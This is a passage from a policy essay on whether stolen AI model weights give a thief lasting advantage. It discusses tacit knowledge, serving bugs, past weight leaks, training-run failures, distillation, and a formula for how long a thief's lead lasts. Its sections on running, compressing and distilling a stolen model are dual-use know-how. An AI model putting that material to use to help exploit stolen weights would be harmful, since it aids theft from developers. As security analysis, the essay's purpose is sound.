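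- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models, in one case for about nine days.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, upset the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens. It affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

Anthropic took weeks to sort out these faults, even though it has the weights, the software and the people who wrote it. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and the faults produced different symptoms on each, which made users' complaints hard to interpret. Experience seems to count in this kind of work, because no document could have listed a compiler bug that nobody had found.

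A thief would avoid some of these problems. The first fault can't happen on a single server, and using only one kind of chip leaves fewer combinations to test. Claude also kept working even when the faults were at their worst. Some users got some worse answers, which a thief might not mind much.

Changing chips is likely to cause more trouble. Software that a developer has tuned for TPUs may need a lot of rewriting before it runs well on Nvidia's chips, and more for a chip that few people have used for large models. A thief in a country that can't buy the developer's chips would have to do this rewriting himself. The compiler bug suggests what could go wrong, since the compiler mistranslated correct code for a particular chip.

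Moving between generations of the same company's chips is easier. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running that model, explains that the newest Nvidia chips in its examples do four-bit arithmetic directly. On older chips, vLLM has to use a workaround that still saves memory but doesn't provide the extra speed. The guide also warns that the four-bit version does worse than the larger one on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens. Without that warning, a thief who compressed a stolen model to fit his chips might not learn this until the model began misreading long documents.

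This evidence is about established chips with good software. We can't use it to estimate how long it would take to move a large model to a chip with poor software, which could be the most important obstacle for a thief under export controls.

### Three leaks

In three well-known cases, outsiders have run weights that the owner had not meant to publish. In October 2022, NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The material that spread online included its image model and source code. NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion, whose weights and code were public. Hobbyists already had free programs for running Stable Diffusion, and within days they were using those programs to make pictures with NovelAI's model.

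Meta announced its LLaMA language models in late February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. On 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest model on an ordinary laptop by compressing the weights to four bits each.

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user published a compressed model called Miqu. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral sold only as a service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old Mistral model. Popular free programs could already read the file's format, so anyone whose computer had enough memory could run the model immediately.

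The longest of these delays was a week or two. By comparison, Pakistan took six years to complete a centrifuge from Khan's drawings. If tacit knowledge had been a serious obstacle to running weights, at least some people who downloaded these models should have been stuck for longer.

All three were easy cases, though. NovelAI's model was a variant of a public one, and Mistral had built Miqu on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Before LLaMA leaked, Meta had published code for running it and a paper on its architecture. The models were also small by today's standards. These leaks therefore don't show whether outsiders could run a very large model whose architecture the developer had kept secret.

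The leaks were also public, which helped the people who downloaded the files. Once Gerganov released his program, everyone else could use it, so only one of the thousands of hobbyists had to be good enough to write it. A government that steals weights in secret has only its own staff and can't ask for help on a forum without giving itself away. It has no reason to announce the theft, and the developer may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet. How often weights have been stolen, and how well the thieves have used them, therefore can't be determined from the public record.

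### What a thief would lack

An open-weight release is in some ways like a friendly technology transfer. Mistral lists the chips that will run Large 3 and the formats that suit each. Moonshot lets hosts test its models before release and works with the groups that write serving software. A thief who took only the weights of a secret model would get none of this help, so the hosts' experience makes his task look easier than it would be.

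A thief would also have some advantages over Moonshot's first hosts. The software that runs a model has to be near the weights, and the NovelAI leak included source code. A thief who gets both may know more about running the stolen model than the hosts knew about running Moonshot's. He doesn't have to make a profit, so he can leave the weights uncompressed and accept slow answers. He can also use other AI models to help him find faults, because the job is entirely reading and changing programs. The engineers who struggled with sapphire or centrifuges had no comparable help.

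The thief can also change a setting, ask the model a question and see the answer in seconds, and a mistake wastes only a little electricity. Moonshot's full set of tests for later Kimi models took about 15 hours on two servers. A weapons designer might have waited years for a test. Skills learned through trial and error should therefore come much faster here than in any of the weapons programmes.

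A direct test would be to give a good engineering team only the weights of a large model with an unfamiliar architecture, and time how long the team took to match the developer's scores. A second team could also get the serving software, and a third could get help from one of the developer's engineers. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Judging by the evidence from hosts and leaks, a team with the software would probably succeed in days or weeks on chips it knew. How long a team with only the weights would take is much less certain, because it depends on how unusual the architecture is.

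### Whether weights hold tacit knowledge

Nobody can work out a skill by reading a weights file. A developer whose model translates contracts well could not write down the rules it follows, just as the pump fitter could not write down everything she does. In this respect the file is like tacit knowledge. But the usual definition assumes that tacit knowledge can't be written in symbols or passed on without spending time with a practitioner. A weights file, like explicit knowledge, consists entirely of symbols, and anyone can copy it without that contact.

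Collins's example of knowledge that people may never be able to explain was how to form acceptable sentences in their native language. Language models can now form such sentences without anyone having had to discover the rules first, as with the PCR machine, and anyone who copies a model's file also copies this ability.

Collins has long doubted that machines can have the most important kind of tacit knowledge, the collective kind. In his view, people learn what counts as a good joke or a polite refusal, and keep up as the standards change, by living among other people in a way that computers don't. He argues that when a machine seems to have such knowledge, people are usually supplying it without noticing. He and Rodrigo Ribeiro examined a Japanese bread-making machine whose developer had trained with a master baker. Management writers had said the machine contained the baker's tacit knowledge.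 Ribeiro and Collins replied that it reproduced only some of what the baker did, and that its designers and home users made up for the rest.

The Kimi case partly supports Collins's objection. Some of the reliability that customers saw on Moonshot's service came from engineers who had added the Enforcer and the program that renamed old tool calls. A thief who got only the weights would not have their work, but he could do similar work himself, just as a family in any country could learn to use the bread machine. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that a model understands what it writes than against the idea that a thief could use the model.

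The fluency of recent models also makes it harder to believe that a machine needs a life in society to use language well. Collins could answer that the models get this fluency from text written by people who have such a life. If so, a thief who takes the weights can use that fluency too.

There is some evidence that models pick up working habits that nobody wrote down as instructions. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at a large software company that gave an AI assistant to some of them before others. The assistant was trained on records of past conversations, including which ones had gone well, and suggested replies during conversations with customers. Workers with the assistant solved roughly 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled and least experienced improved by around 30 per cent, while the best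 hardly improved. The weaker workers also began to write more like the stronger ones.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond interpret this as the assistant spreading the best workers' habits to everybody else, which would explain why the best workers gained so little. Another possible explanation is that the assistant also pointed workers to technical documents, and finding the right page quickly helps a beginner more than an expert. But the workers kept some of their improvement when the assistant was out of service, which suggests that they had learned something from it. The company had recorded its best workers doing their jobs rather than asking them to explain what they did.

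If this interpretation is right, a thief who stole the assistant's weights would get part of what he could otherwise get only by hiring the workers, and he could copy it for all his employees. But he would get only what showed up in the conversations. Stealing the leading models of 2025 would have done little for the beginners in the biology trial, since about half of them already had access to those models and did no better on the core tasks than the rest. A model can do a translator's work because translation is entirely text, but a person still has to do the physical work in a biology lab.

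A stolen model's abilities also stay as they were on the day of the theft. When a software company changes its products, an assistant trained on last year's conversations will give customers outdated advice until somebody retrains it, which takes knowledge that is not in the weights.

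## Building the next model after a theft

A thief who can run a stolen model may still be unable to make a better one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between stealing a model's weights and stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A thief can use stolen weights at once, without doing any research, while stolen insights give him nothing to run but help with every model he trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who had stolen the method before its inventors published it could have made each of his later models more useful.

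The difference matters because models go out of date quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer who kept up with these improvements could get nearly three times as much from the same chips each year. A thief who has only the weights has to find such improvements himself or wait for someone to publish them.

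### What the weights leave out

| Missing from the weights | What the developer uses it for | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and other material the model learns from, cleaned and mixed in chosen proportions | Files |
| Training recipe | The settings, and the order of the stages | Code, settings files and notes |
| Practice environments | Tasks with automatic marking, on which the model improves by trial and error | Programs |
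| Records of failed experiments | Knowing what not to try again | Logs, messages and memory |
| Cluster operation | Keeping hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks | Software and engineers' experience |
| Research judgement | Choosing the next experiment and noticing a bad result | Mostly people |

Everything in the table except the judgement and some of the engineers' experience is explicit knowledge, so a more thorough thief could take it along with the weights. The training data may be the hardest part to take because of its size. Hugging Face, a company that trains and publishes open models, used about 24 terabytes of data to train SmolLM3, a small model with three billion parameters. That is about 4,000 times the size of the finished weights, which take up six gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

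Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. But the weights show only the developer's final design, and a thief who wants to improve on it would also like to know which alternatives the developer tried and why they failed.

Those experiments can be expensive. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company keeps using its chips after the run. Even so, someone who already knew which run to do would save a lot of money.

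### Insights in code, conversations and heads

A developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but it can't confine its insights this way because its staff need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe research code on developers' own hard drives, findings in chat messages and documents, and unfinished experiments in abandoned code repositories. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others are simple enough to explain in a conversation. Experts at their workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, which is central to most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

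An idea that somebody can pass on at a party is explicit knowledge, even if nobody has written it down. The RAND category therefore mixes unwritten explicit knowledge with skill that people could not easily explain. A thief can get the first kind much more easily, since a single talkative employee may be enough.

Former employees can supply both kinds. They may not realise that something they learned at work is a secret, and they take their experience with them even if they take no files. The experts rated former employees as a feasible source even for the least capable attackers. Only twenty experts took part, and they judged what an attacker could do rather than counting actual thefts, so their ratings don't show how often former employees have helped a rival. But an AI company that openly hires a competitor's researcher gets much of what China got from the retired ASML engineers, without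 having to give the researcher a false name.

Protecting insights can also make research harder. At the strictest of RAND's five security levels, staff cannot work in more than one of the most secret compartments, face travel restrictions, and may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that separating people this way is particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A developer could duplicate its own work, as secretive weapons programmes did.

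They also say that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough chips, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The studies of factories found much the same. A company that already trains large models could use a stolen recipe within weeks, while a government that has never trained a large model might first have to learn what the recipe's terms mean.

### What happens during a training run

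Several developers have published accounts of their training runs, which give some idea of what a recipe leaves out. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model meant to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers had kept. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper but had not released its weights, so Meta's team was in the opposite position to a thief who has weights and no recipe. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they largely followed the published settings, but they still had to improvise.

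Meta trained the model on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood calculates from the published records that the job ran only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

The run also went wrong for reasons other than broken hardware. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text and should fall during training, sometimes shot up. The engineers found that they could often rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and making smaller adjustments from there. But training was already becoming unstable at some checkpoints, and the team had to learn which internal measurements indicated a healthy one. Midway through the run, they also tried a different method of updating the weights, but progress soon stopped, so they changed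 back.

Meta's finished model, OPT, roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of sixteen standard tests. Meta's experience suggests that a capable team with a published recipe and plenty of practice can get a similar result without a teacher. OPT appeared about two years after the GPT-3 paper, but we can't attribute the whole delay to missing skill, because we don't know when Meta decided to build it or how long it waited for chips.

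Hugging Face had already trained several models when it began SmolLM3, but it still ran into trouble. The company's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a run on 384 chips that lasted nearly a month. Within hours the run slowed badly because the storage system kept removing data the chips still needed. The team moved the data, but the run was still slow, this time because of a program that built an index. The index grew with the planned length of the run, so short tests had not exposed the problem. The engineers replaced the program, and the loss became erratic. Somebody remembered a similar fault from a few years earlier, which led them to the answer.

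The most serious fault did not show up in the loss. After a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the new model, though nearly twice as big as its predecessor, was doing worse on tests than the predecessor had at the same stage. The engineers had split the model between pairs of chips and mistakenly given both chips in each pair the same random starting numbers. The fix took only a few lines of code, but they had to restart training from the beginning.

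They found the cause within a day because they had already tested almost everything else. They knew there was a fault only because they had kept checkpoints of the earlier model to compare with. A thief who copied a finished model from a customer-facing server would probably get no checkpoints from the middle of its training to compare with his own run.

Some published advice also did not suit the new model. One study recommended making a quarter of the training data computer code. When Hugging Face tried this, the model's scores on English tests fell significantly, and the team settled on a tenth. Tupolev's engineers faced a similar decision when they couldn't get aluminium in American thicknesses. A thief with a complete recipe could rely on it as long as he followed it exactly, but he would have to use his own judgement if he had different chips or wanted a different kind of model.

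### Craft that people have written down

Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and thinks a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper. The missing knowledge was mostly what Collins calls relational, rather than the kind Polanyi described, since people could have written it down but usually hadn't bothered. Nearly all the faults the playbook reports are easy to describe, and anyone can now read about them.

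Software has also taken over some of the work, as PCR machines did. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, there were 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Restarting the training by hand, as engineers had done with OPT two years earlier, would have meant working day and night. Automatic systems handled about 99 per cent of the failures.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides, teaches these lessons to people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. It covers automatic restarts and do's and don'ts from real runs. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, which announces the model of the same name, gives the exact data mixture for each stage of the model's training. The playbook estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now do the initial training of a model like Llama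 3.

That estimate comes from people who have done the work many times and may have forgotten how much they know, as the virologists apparently had. The published accounts also concern models far smaller than the ones a thief would most want to surpass. The leading developers don't say what goes wrong in their largest runs, and some faults appear only at a larger scale, as the growing index did. So an outsider can learn much of the craft from documents but can't tell how much of it will still apply at the frontier.

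### The reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company published the weights and a paper describing the method, but not all the details of the training. Other groups soon tried to work out the missing details. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of their work, reports that they reached comparable performance with similar training procedures and entirely open data.

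The survey focuses on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on worked examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A group could use either method without a teacher in Polanyi's sense, by trying a setting, looking at the scores and trying another.

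These groups were in nearly the same position as a thief who has a model's weights and a summary of how its developer made it. They succeeded within a few months, which is good evidence that this part of the craft requires little tacit knowledge.

The evidence is weaker for training a whole model. Both methods start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. The groups could download one for free, so they didn't have to go through anything like Meta's two months with OPT. They could also learn from one another's published results, while a government working in secret could read others' results but not share its own. Groups that failed to reproduce R1 were less likely to write a paper about it, so we can't work out from the survey what proportion succeeded.

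### Training with the help of a stolen model

The simplest way for a thief to improve on a stolen model is to continue training it. Hugging Face advises that training an existing model on another trillion tokens costs less than training a new one on more than ten trillion. A thief could teach the stolen model a language it handles badly or update its knowledge.

This kind of training can damage abilities the model already has. Weights & Biases' *HuggingFace's new LLM SmolLM3* describes how Hugging Face made SmolLM3 better at following instructions, then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint to protect its ability to handle long texts. A thief could similarly combine his retrained model with the original stolen copy. He would still need good tests to notice the damage, and the weights don't include them.

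The thief could also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. He could make a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or put the abilities into an architecture that suits his own chips. Developers do this openly with models whose weights are public. According to Weights & Biases, Hugging Face used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write examples of reasoning where SmolLM3's training data had too few.

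Distilling a model that is already on sale doesn't require a theft, since anyone can pay for its answers and train on them. Having the weights is still an advantage. The owner of a public service may notice a customer who asks a million carefully chosen questions and cut him off, but can't do this to a thief running his own copy. The thief can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which contains more information than the chosen token alone.

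A new model that only imitates the stolen one will tend to inherit its mistakes. To do better, the thief needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, he can have the stolen model attempt each problem many times, check the answers automatically and train the new model only on the correct ones. The new model may be more reliable than the stolen one as a result. This is harder in subjects where no program can check the answers, because the thief may struggle to replace the developer's practice environments and paid experts. All these methods also need chips, which the thief may have trouble buying.

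### The stolen model as a researcher

The stolen model might also do some of the research. If it could do the work of the developer's engineers, the thief would not need the people he could not hire.

Anthropic's figures suggest that models already do much of the work in at least one company. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude, supervised by people, was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. All these figures are self-reported, and the September ones are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They also don't show how much faster the research went. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, a model that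 writes all their code will not speed them up much.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), an outside test, was less encouraging for the thief. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the outcome fits the LabBench test, where agents were also poor at choosing experiments. A stolen model may be able to do the engineering but not supply the judgement, which is also what the stolen documents are least likely to contain.

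Better models might speed up research, which would produce still better models. Whether this keeps going depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. As a made-up example, suppose a new model lets a team work twice as fast. If the next improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the team will finish it in three-quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, the team will need 50% longer, and progress will slow down. Anthropic's figures measure who does the work, not how much harder it is getting, so they don't settle which case is closer to the truth.

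Even if the loop kept going, that alone would not let the thief catch up, because the developer has the same model, everything in the table above, and probably more chips to run the model on. The theft would help the thief most if he already had good researchers and plenty of chips and lacked only a model as capable as the developer's.

### How quickly the advantage runs out

A thief who can't improve a stolen model has an advantage only until someone publishes one as good. Suppose open-weight models take four months to match the best models on sale, although the actual gap changes over time. If the thief steals a model on the day of its release and runs it immediately, anyone can download an equally good model four months later.

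A slightly fuller calculation allows for the other things that matter:

lead in months = (gap + head start − delay) / (1 − pace)

The gap is the four months. The head start is the time between the theft and the model's release, and the delay is how long the thief takes to get the model running. The pace is how fast he then improves it, as a fraction of the rate at which free models improve.

| Case | Calculation | Lead |
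|---|---|---|
| Stolen on release and running at once | 4 / 1 | 4 months |
| Stolen on release, one month to get it running | (4 − 1) / 1 | 3 months |
| Stolen two months before release, one month to get it running | (4 + 2 − 1) / 1 | 5 months |
| The same, but the thief improves it at half the pace of free models | 5 / (1 − 0.5) | 10 months |

In the last case, the know-how doubles the length of the thief's lead, so it is worth as much as the stolen model. A thief who could improve his model as fast as free models improve would never fall behind them, but he would then be a serious developer in his own right.

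The lead would also last longer if the companies that publish their weights stopped doing so, if governments restricted publication, or if developers held back their best models for several months and the thief could steal them during that time. It would be shorter if a rival published a strong model early, or if unfamiliar chips made the stolen model hard to run. The thief could also steal the next model if the developer had not discovered how he took the first.

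A single gap for all abilities is a simplification. A free model might match the stolen one in mathematics within weeks and still be worse at finding flaws in software a year later. After a free model overtakes it, the stolen model will still translate documents as well as before, but it may become much less useful for breaking into computers, because the people defending those computers will have better models by then.

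### Lessons from nuclear espionage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, because a government that controls the supply of either can limit who builds nuclear weapons or dangerous AI. They want states to track chips and to protect the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists and small pariah states.

The history of the first Soviet bomb suggests that the two kinds of control depend on each other. The Western allies tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, which made it harder for the Soviet Union to produce enough uranium 235 for the simpler kind of bomb. But Soviet spies had sent home a design for a plutonium bomb, and the country could make plutonium from the poorer ore it had. In the same way, a stolen technique that halves the computing needed for training helps a country short of chips as much as doubling its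 supply would. Export controls on chips therefore achieve less if the developers' methods leak.

Stolen information can be valuable even if it saves little time. The historian Michael Gordin points out that Soviet scientists checked the spies' material so laboriously that they may not have finished the bomb any sooner, but he thinks the material spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Similarly, an AI team that knows a rival's method worked at full scale can commit its chips to one large run instead of spreading them over several ideas, most of which will fail.

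How much a thief gains also depends on the kind of information he steals. If progress comes mainly from using more chips and data, clever ideas help him less, though he could still use the details of how to prepare the data and run the chips. The atomic spies handed over about 10,000 pages, enough for a lot of engineering detail, but they could not hand over the ability to tell a promising problem from a dull one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has written that doctoral students acquire this "taste" partly by watching how their supervisors react to their ideas. A thief can't steal that experience, but he may be able to hire someone who has it.

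A developer that drives out foreign researchers for fear of leaks could give away more skill than a spy would have taken. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer whom it suspected, without proof, of disloyalty, and he went on to build missiles for China.

The comparison with nuclear weapons probably has limits. A stolen model can help to build its successor by writing code and generating training data, but a stolen bomb design could not help to design the next bomb. A model can also lose its advantage within months, while a bomb built to a 1945 design would still be a terrible weapon today. Espionage may have saved the Soviet Union about two years. Saving that much time would be a much bigger advantage in AI, if a thief could sustain it.

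Atomic bombs also had few makers and almost no customers. AI companies sell their products to the public, publish some of their research and hire one another's staff, so a competitor can learn a lot without spying. The closest equivalent in 1945 was the Smyth Report, which Soviet engineers used as a general guide and a checklist of problems to solve. An AI developer that has fallen behind can read thousands of such reports. This openness makes theft less necessary but also helps a thief understand a stolen file.

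Even if the analogy with nuclear weapons were perfect, we could not use it to predict how long a particular thief would need to build a successor model, because the history of the Soviet bomb shows only how long one unusually capable country took. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. They also ask how long countries or companies with different starting points would take to reach a given level of AI.
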